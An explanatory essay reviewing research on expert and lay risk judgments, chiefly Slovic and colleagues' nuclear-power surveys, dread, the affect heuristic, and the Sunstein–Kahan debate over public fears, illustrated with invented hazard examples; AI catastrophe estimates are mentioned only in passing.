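# Expert and lay judgments of risk: does expertise remove bias, and whose estimates of AI catastrophe does the evidence discredit?

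## What is a risk judgment, and what would it mean for one to be biased?

A risk judgment is a person's rating or estimate of how risky something is, such as a reactor, a pesticide or swimming. Since the 1970s psychologists have compared scientists' risk judgments with the public's. The differences affect policy. According to the psychologist Paul Slovic (2010), in *The Psychology of Risk*, the US Environmental Protection Agency for years spent most of its budget on hazardous waste because the public thought it urgent, while experts considered hazards such as indoor air pollution more serious. Researchers, forecasters and the public now also give very different estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

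The best-known contrast between expert and lay judgments of risk concerns nuclear power. In the surveys behind *Rating the Risks* (1979), college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth, well below X-rays and ordinary electric power. Concluding that the experts were right and the public was wrong assumes that both groups were answering the same question, that the experts knew the answer, and that only evidence had influenced either group.

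### The basic terms

In *Risk*, a 1989 US National Research Council guide to controversies over risk, Baruch Fischhoff uses "hazard" to mean any activity or technology, such as a dam, that produces a risk. The size of that risk depends on what one measures. Technical experts usually have in mind expected deaths, which is the number of people an accident would kill multiplied by the probability of the accident. A dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a collapse that kills 5,000 people has an expected toll of half a death a year. By this measure, it is as risky as a road on which one person dies every two years.

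Even counting deaths requires choosing a measure. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. Slovic, who takes the example from earlier work by Crouch and Wilson, points out that a government that needs a fixed amount of coal has reason to prefer deaths per ton, while a union leader has reason to prefer deaths per employee. Both figures are correct, which is why Fischhoff, Watson and Hope (1984), in *Defining Risk*, called the choice of a definition "a political act".

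People can express a risk judgment as a rating or as a probability, and the two are not interchangeable. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) collected ratings by asking Turkish helicopter pilots to score incidents such as birdstrikes from 0 for no risk to 100 for maximum risk. Researchers can use accident records to check whether the pilots put the incidents in the right order, but not whether a score of 60 is correct. A probability or a frequency, such as deaths per year, has a unit, so researchers can also check its size where records exist. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) asked for frequencies because the word "risk" invites people to consider qualities of a hazard other than how often it kills.

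Researchers use psychometric studies to try to identify those qualities. Participants rate many hazards for riskiness, and also on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether people can control the danger, and whether it could kill many at once. Many of these ratings are correlated (people tend to see voluntary risks as controllable and familiar, for instance), so researchers apply factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions recur. "Dread" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, fear and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" combines newness, invisibility, poor understanding and delayed harm. Nuclear power scores near the top on dread, and chemicals score high on unknown risk. Dread predicts laypeople's riskiness ratings much better than unknown risk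 does. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) observed in *Facts vs. Fears* that people do not dread medical X-rays the way they dread reactors, so the dread of reactors isn't simply a fear of radiation.

Affect is a quick feeling that something is good or bad, such as the one the word "cancer" sets off before any reflection. A person who judges both risk and benefit from that feeling is using the affect heuristic, and tends to see things they like as both safe and useful. Slovic describes an experiment by Finucane and colleagues in which people read about the benefits of nuclear power and then rated its risks lower. But how much electricity a reactor supplies is not evidence of how often it fails. If anything, a high benefit should suggest a higher risk, since the two tend to rise together across activities and technologies. The researchers also found that people linked high benefit with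 low risk more strongly when they had to answer in a hurry, as one would expect if people rely more on feeling when they have no time to think.

A worldview is a slower, more general attitude to authority, equality, individual freedom or technology that a person carries from one issue to the next. In a survey of 1,512 Americans, Flynn and colleagues identified a group of white men who judged risks to be extremely low. Of these men, 62.6 percent said they trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 39.7 percent of the other respondents. The survey doesn't show whether trust lowers the risk ratings or whether people who see little danger find it easy to trust.

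Accuracy is how close a judgment comes to the true size or order of the risks. A person can get the order roughly right but the sizes badly wrong. Slovic and his colleagues asked students and League members to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. Participants usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they judged that accidents kill about as many people as diseases, when diseases kill about 15 times as many.

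Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. In a follow-up, participants picked the more frequent of two causes of death and gave odds that they had picked correctly. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time, whereas well-calibrated people would have been right about 99 percent of the time. Someone who knows little can still be perfectly calibrated by guessing on every question, giving even odds each time, and being right half the time. Measuring calibration takes many answers, so nobody can judge it from a single forecast of an event that has never happened.

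Accuracy is hard to establish where deaths are too rare to count. Fischhoff wrote, "Although there are actual risks, nobody knows what they are." In his view, an expert's figure is also a perception, and it contains more judgment the further the expert has to go beyond the data. Slovic went further in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), arguing that danger is real but risk is "socially constructed". People's estimates of deaths can still be wrong on this view if the number of deaths is a fact and the decision to call that number "the risk" is a convention. That reading would make the view consistent with Slovic's own practice of checking such estimates against public health statistics.

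### What "bias" can mean

Someone who calls a risk judgment biased may mean any of three things. The person judging may have a fact wrong, such as how often an accident happens. They may have the facts right but use "risk" to mean something other than expected deaths. Or something other than evidence, such as an employer or a feeling, may have influenced their judgment.

An invented case shows how these can differ. A large cold store on the edge of a town is cooled with ammonia, which is poisonous. Suppose we know the true figures, which is rare in practice. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that kills 200 people, or 0.2 expected deaths a year. The town's ring road kills two people a year.

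A teacher in the town ranks the cold store as a greater risk than the road. She has read about leaks elsewhere and puts the chance of one at the cold store at 1 in 50 a year, which would mean four expected deaths a year. She defines risk as the company's engineers do, and she has weighed what she read as fairly as she could. Her estimate is wrong, and she would change her mind if she learned the correct figure.

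Her neighbour, a retired bus driver, also ranks the cold store above the road, but he accepts the figure of 1 in 1,000 and can do the multiplication. He thinks that losing 200 neighbours in one night is worse than losing the same number singly over a century, and that it matters that drivers choose to drive while nobody downwind chose the ammonia. A leaflet with the correct statistics would leave him where he was. (Whether his weighting is itself a mistake is a separate dispute.)

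An accountant who works for the company ranks the cold store below the road and gives exactly the right figure, 0.2 deaths a year. But she took it from a company brochure, and she would still have said 1 in 1,000 if the inspection records had supported 1 in 50. She has her facts right and defines risk in the usual way, but she gives her answer out of loyalty, and it happens to be correct.

If researchers asked only "how risky is it?", they would group the teacher with the bus driver as worried members of the public and count the accountant as well informed. To tell the three apart, they need other methods. They can find the teacher's error by checking estimates against records. They can identify the bus driver by asking about deaths and "risk" separately. Fischhoff reports that when researchers did this, laypeople's estimates of deaths were fairly close to the experts', but their answers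 about risk were quite different. The accountant is the hardest to identify, but researchers can compare people who have the same knowledge and different employers, or they can change a feeling while leaving the evidence about danger unchanged, as Finucane and colleagues did.

*Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found that toxicologists in industry, universities and government judged chemical risks differently. Such a gap, called an affiliation effect, is a reason to think that something besides shared evidence influences their judgments. But it doesn't show which group's judgments are biased, or even that the employer caused the difference, since people who already thought chemicals were safe may have been more willing to take jobs in industry.

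The three also mix in real people. A film like *Jaws* can frighten viewers and, because its scenes come easily to mind, raise their estimate of how often sharks attack.

### Who counts as an expert

The experts in the early comparisons were risk assessors, whose work includes estimating the chance of an accident from the chances of the component failures that could lead to it. Wright and colleagues describe the 15 experts in one of these studies as a heterogeneous group. For their own study, they recruited underwriters, whose job includes judging people's chances of dying. Other researchers have asked toxicologists about chemicals, physical scientists about nuclear technology, and computer specialists about the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail on reaching the year 2000. A finding about one of these groups may not hold for another. Schmid (2016), writing in the *Bulletin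 of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that dividing people into experts and laypeople is often of little use unless one specifies the kind and level of expertise.

Expert groups differ from the public in more than knowledge. Thomson and colleagues report that 93 percent of the experts in the millennium-bug study were men, compared with 63 percent of the laypeople. Men on average rate risks lower than women do, so some of the gap between experts and laypeople in a comparison like this may reflect gender rather than knowledge of computers.

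Expertise is also narrow. Fischhoff counts scientists as laypeople outside the field they trained in. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), a summary from a European project on disasters, describes a study in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low but rated the risk from radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. CARISMAND takes this to show that the effect of expertise doesn't extend beyond the specialism. But the specialists may have favoured their own technology, or they may have judged radon correctly, since it does cause lung cancer.

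A job title is weak evidence of good judgment. Bolger and Wright, whose framework Thomson and colleagues adopt, expect professionals to judge well when the question resembles their daily work and they regularly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns this the next day, but an engineer who puts the chance of a dam failure at 1 in 10,000 a year will probably retire without finding out. Detailed investigations of accidents can partly make up for the missing feedback. Bolger and Wright see no reason to expect a professional to do better than a novice when the task is unfamiliar and there is no feedback.

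This is one reason why skill in building or repairing a thing may not carry over to judging its dangers. Builders work daily on how the thing functions, but much of the danger lies in failures that nobody has listed. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. They removed about half of the branches for some participants and asked how many failures belonged under "all other problems". In one version, students who saw the shortened diagram should have raised that share from about 8 percent to 47 percent, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as likely to overlook what was missing. In AI, likewise, many people build systems without studying how those systems could cause a disaster.

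Sometimes the people with the missing knowledge are not considered experts. Fischhoff notes that investigations after accidents often reveal that a machine's operators knew of problems its designers had missed. An inquiry into a pipeline in northern Canada revealed that native residents knew of dangers from moving ice that the planners were unaware of.

Fischhoff also separates "expert opinions", which rest on technical knowledge, from "the opinions of experts", which mix that knowledge with values. A reactor physicist who puts the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 10,000 a year is giving an expert opinion. If she adds that this is safe enough, she is weighing the danger against the value of the electricity, and her training in physics gives her no special authority to do that for other people.

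## What did the first studies of nuclear power and other hazards find?

For *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein surveyed four groups of Americans. Three were lay groups: 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students, and 25 business and professional people from the Active Club, a community service organisation. The fourth group, the experts, consisted of 15 people from around the country whose work involved assessing risks.

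### How the groups ranked 30 hazards

Everyone rated the same 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and pesticides to skiing and home appliances. They first ranked them from least to most risky, then gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item they thought 20 times as risky got 200. The same team had League members rate the same list in a 1978 study. Its instructions, which Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) reused in *What makes risk acceptable?*, told people to consider "the risk of dying" from each item, to ignore its benefits, and to accept that the task was "difficult, if not impossible".

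Here are the ranks for half of the list, in the experts' order, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | Experts | League | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Surgery | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
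| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| Contraceptives | 11 | 20 | 9 | 22 |
| Food preservatives | 14 | 25 | 12 | 28 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Vaccinations | 25 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Spray cans | 26 | 14 | 13 | 23 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |

All four groups put motor vehicles, handguns and smoking in their top five. Across the full list, the League's and the experts' ranks correlate at about 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Nuclear power is the most famous result in the table and the least typical, and it alone accounts for about a fifth of the disagreement, measured by squared difference in rank.

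The lay groups also disagreed with one another. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth and thought pesticides and spray cans were much safer than the League and the students did. The claim that the public ranked nuclear power first is therefore true only of the League and the students, both small groups. The League sample probably leaned against nuclear power to begin with, since the researchers described it in the 1978 study as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group".

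### Deaths in an ordinary year

To find out what people meant by "risky", the researchers compared the ratings with technical estimates of how many Americans each hazard killed per year, which they found for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' average ratings correlated with these estimates at 0.92, the League's at 0.62, the Active Club's at 0.56 and the students' at 0.50. Squaring these correlations shows that the death tolls account for about 85 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings, 38 percent in the League's and 25 percent in the students'. The researchers concluded that the experts used "risk" to mean annual deaths.

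The lay correlations may have been lower partly because laypeople didn't know the death tolls. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Participants estimated that botulism killed 183 Americans a year, when it killed about two, and that heart disease killed about 24,000, when it killed about 738,000.

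Some of these errors match patterns in news coverage. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts. Diseases kill almost 100 times as many people as homicides do, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. The number of deaths a newspaper reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates of how many die from that cause. The correlation doesn't prove that newspapers mislead their readers, since editors may also print what readers already care about.

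Ignorance of death tolls cannot explain the ranking of nuclear power, though, because laypeople thought it killed very few people. When the researchers asked League members and students how many people each hazard would kill in an average year, the geometric mean for nuclear power, which limits the influence of a few enormous answers, was about 20 for the League and 27 for the students. Each was that group's lowest figure for any hazard on the list. Technical estimates ranged from 16 to 600, so both lay figures were near the low end.

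In an account reposted by Ethical Psychology, Fischhoff describes his surprise that people who strongly opposed nuclear power believed it killed hardly anyone in a normal year. He and his colleagues wondered whether they had defined risk too narrowly by asking about normal years. Technical experts also gave a low figure in answer to the same question.

### The disaster multiplier

The researchers therefore asked a second question, which was how many times more people each hazard would kill if next year were particularly disastrous. They called this number the disaster multiplier. The typical multiplier for motor vehicles was below 2, since road deaths vary little even in a terrible year. For nuclear power it was 107 among League members and 88 among students.

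Multiplying a person's two answers gives the number of deaths they expected in a disastrous year. For example, someone who expected 20 deaths in an average year and 500 times as many in a disastrous one expected 10,000 deaths in the disastrous year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than 25 percent expected 100,000 or more. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths.

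Laypeople's estimates varied enormously. A large minority expected deaths on the scale of a war, but about 60 percent of respondents expected 10,000 deaths or fewer. Multiplying the League's two typical answers gives about 2,100, which is below the official maximum. This comparison is rough, because the official figure leaves out later deaths from cancer and respondents may have included them.

*Rating the Risks* attributes "much or all" of the mismatch between nuclear power's risk ratings and its death toll to this potential for disaster. It seems to explain much of the mismatch, but probably not all. The researchers asked how bad a disastrous year would be but not how often one would occur, and expected deaths depend on both. Slovic and colleagues report that opponents of nuclear power thought a serious accident likely within their lifetime and imagined hundreds of thousands or even millions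 of deaths. One accident in 50 years that killed 100,000 people would average 2,000 deaths a year, and one that killed a million would average 20,000. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads at the time. Someone who expected either accident and cared only about expected deaths would still rank motor vehicles first, so people who put nuclear power first were probably responding to something else as well.

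The sizes of these lay estimates also call for some caution, because small changes in a question can produce very different numbers. Fischhoff and MacGregor asked one group how many of every 100,000 people who catch influenza die of it, and the average answer was 393. They told another group that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die. The average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Since phrasing changed the flu estimate more than sixtyfold, a direct question about the worst nuclear accident might have produced quite different figures from the multiplier. Phrasing is much less able to explain why the multiplier was about 100 for nuclear power and below 2 for cars, since people answered the same question about both.

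### Dread

All four groups also rated the 30 hazards on nine qualities, including dread. Average ratings were similar across the groups, including the experts. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme for being involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. In each group, factor analysis reduced the nine qualities to the same two dimensions.

For the League and the students, four things together predicted a hazard's average risk rating almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95: the deaths they expected in a normal year, the disaster multiplier, dread, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. Experts apparently saw nuclear power as being as dreadful as everyone else did, but didn't count dread towards its risk.

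This result is the main source of the view that experts judge risk dispassionately, but the researchers' measure of dread was flawed. In the version of the scale that Fox-Glassman and Weber reproduce, respondents rate whether a hazard is one that "people have learned to live with" or one that people greatly dread. An expert who doesn't dread reactors can truthfully give nuclear power a high score because other people dread it. The similar ratings may therefore show only that experts knew how the public felt. If so, it isn't surprising that the ratings didn't predict the experts' own judgments of risk.

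The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has made a broader complaint. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argues that researchers have not measured dread appropriately, that it does little to explain risk judgments, and that psychometric models leave most of the variation in those judgments unexplained. Weak explanatory power is compatible with a correlation of 0.95 because dread predicts a hazard's average rating much better than it predicts a particular person's rating. The 0.95 describes averages over whole groups, and averaging cancels out most of the differences between people. Those differences were large. In the 1978 study, the League members' judgments of risk scored 0.50 for agreement, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means that everyone gives the same order.

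### How much fifteen experts can show

The expert group included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer, a biologist, a biochemist, an environmental policy analyst and a government regulator of hazardous materials. They had experience of risk assessment in general, but no one specialises in all of surgery, handguns, food colouring and reactors, so on most of the 30 items each of them was closer to a well-read outsider than to a specialist.

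The experts could, however, have known the statistics. Risk analysts compile and read tables of deaths by cause, and Slovic and colleagues cite several, including one from 1965 that compares risks per hour of exposure and one from 1979 called "A catalog of risks". If the experts had seen such tables, the correlation of 0.92 shows that they remembered them and took the question to be about deaths. That knowledge would have made their ratings more accurate by this measure, but it isn't evidence that they could judge a hazard for which no table existed.

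The comparison left out five items, including food colouring, because the researchers could find no death estimates for them. The data support the experts best on cars, guns and swimming, where deaths could be counted, and offer little independent support on nuclear power, the hazard people were arguing about. The estimate for nuclear power came from other risk analysts' uncertain calculations about accidents that had not happened.

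Experts can also be badly wrong when they have to go beyond the statistics. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

The small number of hazards also weakens the finding that the experts' ratings were unrelated to dread or the other qualities. With only 30 hazards, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a modest influence of dread on the experts could easily have gone unnoticed. Rowe and Wright, in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, also document methodological weaknesses in the early research.

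Sjöberg went further in a 2002 article, whose title called the supposedly simple structure of experts' risk perception "an urban legend in risk research". In his view, experts' risk judgments have the same structure as the public's and are about as high, except that experts judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be far smaller than the public does. His study of Swedish nuclear specialists with Drottz-Sjöberg, in which radon was the exception, fits this view, since radon seeps out of the ground and no industry produces it.

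CARISMAND summarises the Swedish work as showing that experts' risk perceptions have the same dimensions as the public's. *Rating the Risks* had already reported the same two dimensions in all four groups. The disagreement is over whether those dimensions affect how risky experts say a hazard is. The 1979 evidence that they do not comes from one panel of 15 people and a doubtful measure of dread.

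But Sjöberg's alternative doesn't fit the 1979 rankings very well either. Judging by their job descriptions, the American experts didn't run nuclear plants, yet they ranked nuclear power twentieth. They also differed sharply from the lay groups on X-rays, swimming and mountain climbing, which few if any of them can have been responsible for. Familiarity with death statistics explains these differences better than responsibility does. Responsibility may still matter among specialists like the Swedish ones, but people who manage a hazard usually also know more about it, so a low rating could come from either the responsibility or the knowledge.

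### Later readings and a repeat of the survey

Slovic later thought that the 1979 article had been too harsh on the public. It opened by warning that if people's perceptions are faulty, efforts to protect the public and the environment are likely to be misdirected, which invited readers to assume that the lay rankings were the faulty ones. The tone had already begun to change by 1980, when *Facts vs. Fears*, by Slovic and colleagues, kept almost the same opening but said that public fears of nuclear power "should not be viewed as irrational", partly because the experts disagreed among themselves and had made serious mistakes before.

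They also declined to say which side viewed nuclear power more accurately. Vivid, memorable accidents may lead the public to exaggerate the danger, but the same habit of mind can make experts overlook failures they find hard to picture. They didn't expect events to settle the matter either. Some people thought the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had proved that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others thought it had proved that the safety systems worked.

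The findings about lay people have held up well. In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the original 30 items to 83 Americans recruited online. They excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Of the remaining 75, 33 had rated risk, and their ranking of the items correlated with the 1978 ranking at 0.83. Handguns now came first, with an average score of 77, and nuclear power came second with 64. Nuclear power still had the highest dread rating of any item, and dread influenced risk judgments more than in the original study.

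The participants also said how much safer each hazard would have to become before its risk was acceptable. They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer and motor vehicles about five to eight times safer, even though they had rated nuclear power as riskier. Rating a hazard as high-risk evidently didn't lead them to demand drastic action.

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited no experts, however. Their results make it likely that a new lay group would again rank nuclear power near the top, but don't show whether a new panel of risk assessors would again rank it twentieth.

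## Is the public mistaken, or does it mean something else by risk?

The League members and students who ranked nuclear power as the riskiest hazard may have overestimated the chance of a disaster, or they may have thought something besides the number of deaths made nuclear power worse. Psychologists and legal scholars have long argued over which explanation better fits public fears, partly because the answer affects how much say the public should have over dangerous technologies.

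### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

An invented example helps to separate the two explanations. A steady hazard kills exactly one person every year. A disaster hazard kills nobody in most years, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Each has an expected toll of one death a year. (If the accident killed a million people, its chance would have to be 1 in a million a year for the tolls to match. At 1 in 1,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year.)

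Over 1,000 years, the steady hazard is certain to kill 1,000 people. The disaster hazard has about a 37 percent chance of killing nobody, a 37 percent chance of killing 1,000, and a 26 percent chance of killing 2,000 or more. Someone who lives beside it for 50 years has about a 5 percent chance of seeing an accident.

Anyone who defines risk as expected deaths has to call the two equally risky. Some analysts have proposed giving large accidents more weight by counting N deaths in one accident as N^α separate deaths. The hazards are still equal if α is 1, but if α is 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths, which makes the disaster hazard four times as bad as the steady one. Choosing an α above 1 is a value judgment, and someone can make it while accepting every figure in the example.

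It isn't clear that many people do make it. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of how people respond to social risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for narrowing the range of possible losses while the average stays the same, so a person who has it would choose the steady hazard. One possible reason to choose the disaster hazard is that it offers a good chance that nobody dies. A dislike of many deaths at once therefore probably can't explain nuclear power's rank by itself.

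Slovic and his colleagues rejected the formula for a different reason. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, they argued that no function of the number killed can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents also signal future trouble. Slovic later explained that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains, while a small incident at a nuclear waste store could cause a great deal.

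Reacting strongly to such a signal can be good reasoning about probability. Suppose a woman living near the disaster hazard is 90 percent sure that the official figure of 1 in 1,000 is right, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 50. If an accident happens the next year, she should raise that 10 percent to about 69 percent. She would learn nothing new from a death from the steady hazard. Even before any accident, her doubt raises the expected toll of the disaster hazard from 1 death a year to 2.9, so the two hazards were never equal for her. Her distrust of the official figure is a belief about the facts, and whether it is a mistake depends on how often such figures are wrong.

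### Consent and fairness

Slovic's main argument, which applies however many people die at once, is that measuring risk involves value judgments. He asks whether a risk imposed on a child is more serious than one an adult knowingly accepts, and whether it matters that the people in danger get no benefit. Someone who counts every death equally has already answered no to both questions. Counting lost years of life instead gives more weight to the deaths of young people.

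In the example, suppose the steady hazard kills one mountaineer a year, while the disaster hazard is a chemical plant that threatens a town that gets no benefit from it. A person who cares about consent and fairness can call the plant worse without getting any probability wrong. If the steady hazard killed a bystander each year and the plant endangered only its well-paid staff, the same values would support the opposite ranking, and anyone who still called the plant worse would need another reason.

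Slovic concludes that "the public is not irrational". His argument shows that people could have good reasons for ranking hazards differently from experts, but not that those reasons produced their rankings. His own work on the affect heuristic suggests that feelings produced some of the rankings.

### Whether the qualities cause the fear

Howard Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* (1997), accepted that qualities such as dread and lack of consent go together with public worry, but doubted that they cause it. He examined a list of 19 such qualities that Vincent Covello compiled, drawing on the work of Slovic and others. The list doesn't include expected harm, though Margolis thought that people asked why they worry about a chemical would first say that it is dangerous.

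Margolis also thought the list could justify almost any worry, calling it "a buffet with something to suit any taste". Identifiable victims are supposed to make a risk more worrying, but when the victims are unknown, people can cite uncertainty or delayed effects instead. People treat driving as voluntary, although most have to travel by car and none chose to share the road with drunk drivers. He suspected that people often sense danger first and then describe the hazard as involuntary or unfamiliar.

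He made a similar point about trust, that people may distrust a source because they can't believe its message, as well as the other way round. Polls showed that Americans still had high trust in doctors and scientists, yet reassuring reports from panels of these experts had little effect on the most disputed issues.

Margolis exaggerated when he called worry and expected deaths "essentially uncorrelated". In *Rating the Risks*, the League's ratings tended to rise with the death tolls, though less closely than the experts' ratings did. His doubt about cause and effect still holds, because a survey taken at one time cannot show which judgment came first.

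His own explanation is that people often notice either the danger of an activity or the cost of preventing it, but not both. A one-in-a-million chance of cancer makes people picture someone with cancer, while a million dollars wasted from a government department's budget brings nothing in particular to mind. Someone who sees only the danger thinks "better safe than sorry", and someone who sees only the cost thinks "waste not, want not". People who see both try to balance them.

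This account predicts that public fear will fall when people see what they would lose by taking precautions, even if the danger hasn't changed. Margolis's example is saccharin, an artificial sweetener. When US regulators proposed to ban it as a carcinogen, the public put intense pressure on Congress to stop them. But these people may still have thought saccharin was dangerous and decided it was worth the risk. To test which explanation is right, researchers could tell residents of the town beside the chemical plant what they would lose if it closed. If residents then rated the plant as less dangerous and their exposure as more voluntary, the result would favour Margolis. If they kept their ratings but agreed to let the plant stay, it would favour Slovic.

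The evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Finucane and colleagues, reading about the benefits of nuclear power lowered people's ratings of its risk, as Margolis would expect. But in a survey that Slovic describes, the French were at least as concerned about nuclear risks as Americans were, even though France got about 80 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. The French also saw a greater need for nuclear power and had more trust in the people running it. They apparently accepted a risk that they still rated as high.

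### Fear as a mistake about probability

Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, made a case for relying on experts in 1993. He argued that public misperceptions lead Congress to overreact and regulators to spend heavily on negligible risks. According to Slovic's summary, Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to make risk regulation more consistent.

Suppose the same money could either eliminate the steady hazard or halve the chance of an accident from the disaster hazard. Spending it on the disaster hazard would prevent an average of half a death a year instead of one, so an expected 500 more people would die over 1,000 years. A voter who cares about consent may accept those extra deaths, but one who chooses this option only because they imagine that accidents happen every decade would be making a mistake.

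In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a psychological explanation for such mistakes. When people feel strongly, he wrote, they "focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood", a tendency he called probability neglect. Dan Kahan sets out this explanation in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008) before arguing against it. In the example, a resident would show probability neglect if she feared the chemical plant just as much after engineers had convinced her that the chance of an accident was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The expected toll would have fallen from one death a year to one a century. Caring about consent or about large accidents can justify giving each death extra weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring a hundredfold fall in the chance that anyone dies.

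Mistakes about probability can also make people too calm. If the true chance of an accident at the plant were 1 in 100 a year, ten times the official figure, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of 50 years without one. Residents who had lived through those 50 years might wrongly take them as proof that the plant is safe.

Sunstein wanted to give regulatory power to experts who would compare costs and benefits and whom politicians could not easily pressure. He argued that this needn't override what people want, because they would reject their own fears if they could think them through. That defence assumes careful thought would bring people closer to the experts' views.

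### Fear and reassurance as cultural commitments

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that Sunstein had ignored cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's worldview. Many disputes about risk divide the public, and a general weakness with probabilities doesn't explain why the two sides fear different things. Kahan gives the example of a school shooting. Egalitarians think of the dead children and worry more about guns, while individualists think of the staff, whom the law had forbidden to bring guns to school, and worry more about gun control.

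In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), a retrospective on ten years of research, Kahan reports that the people most disposed to careful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns. If quick, emotional thinking caused these disagreements, those people should have been less divided than others. In a related experiment, participants had to work out from a table of invented results whether gun control had reduced crime. Those who were good with numbers did much better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but had little or no advantage when it didn't.

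Kahan also tested whether feelings matter less once people know more. He and his colleagues asked Americans about nanotechnology. About 80 percent had heard little or nothing about it, but almost 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings had more influence on the opinions of people who already knew something about it, and of people the researchers had informed first. Kahan reads this as evidence that emotion helps people see how a technology bears on their values, which they can't do until they know what it is. He doesn't consider the study conclusive. A simpler explanation is that people who have barely heard of something may answer almost at random, in which case nothing would predict their answers well.

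Some people say openly that the size of a risk isn't what matters to them. In a survey that Kahan cites, 87 percent of those who opposed stricter gun control agreed that the government would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if this greatly reduced crime. Showing them better crime statistics wouldn't address their objection. Kahan still thinks such commitments are open to criticism. He suggests that some patients who fear catching HIV from a surgeon, but calmly accept much larger surgical risks, are expressing condemnation of people they associate with AIDS.

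In the example, an egalitarian and an individualist could agree that the chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident but disagree, because of their values, about whether a decent society would allow it. If the egalitarian instead believed the chance was 1 in 50 and the individualist believed it was 1 in 100,000, at least one of them would be wrong, however much their values had influenced them. Sunstein made this point in his reply to Kahan, writing that it is "hardly undemocratic" for officials to ignore people's errors of fact. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a commitment to democracy forbids officials from simply dismissing these perceptions as failures of reasoning.

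Sunstein is right that a false belief about a probability is still false even when people hold it because of their values. But Kahan's evidence weakens Sunstein's claim that people would agree with the experts if they reflected, and therefore his claim that experts would only be giving people what they really want. A better defence of Sunstein's proposal appears in *Fear of Democracy*, where Kahan and colleagues concede that leaving decisions to experts might at least keep a divisive struggle between worldviews out of the law.

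### What a high rating shows about probability

A person who rates the chemical plant's risk at 90 out of 100 may overestimate the chance of an accident, as the teacher did with the cold store. Or they may accept the official figure and object to something else, as the bus driver did. Sunstein's theory adds a third possibility, that the person neglects probability and would give the same rating whatever the chance was, so the high rating doesn't mean they think an accident is likely.

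Low ratings are equally ambiguous. A person may think an accident at a plant is quite likely and still rate its risk as low because the staff chose to work there.

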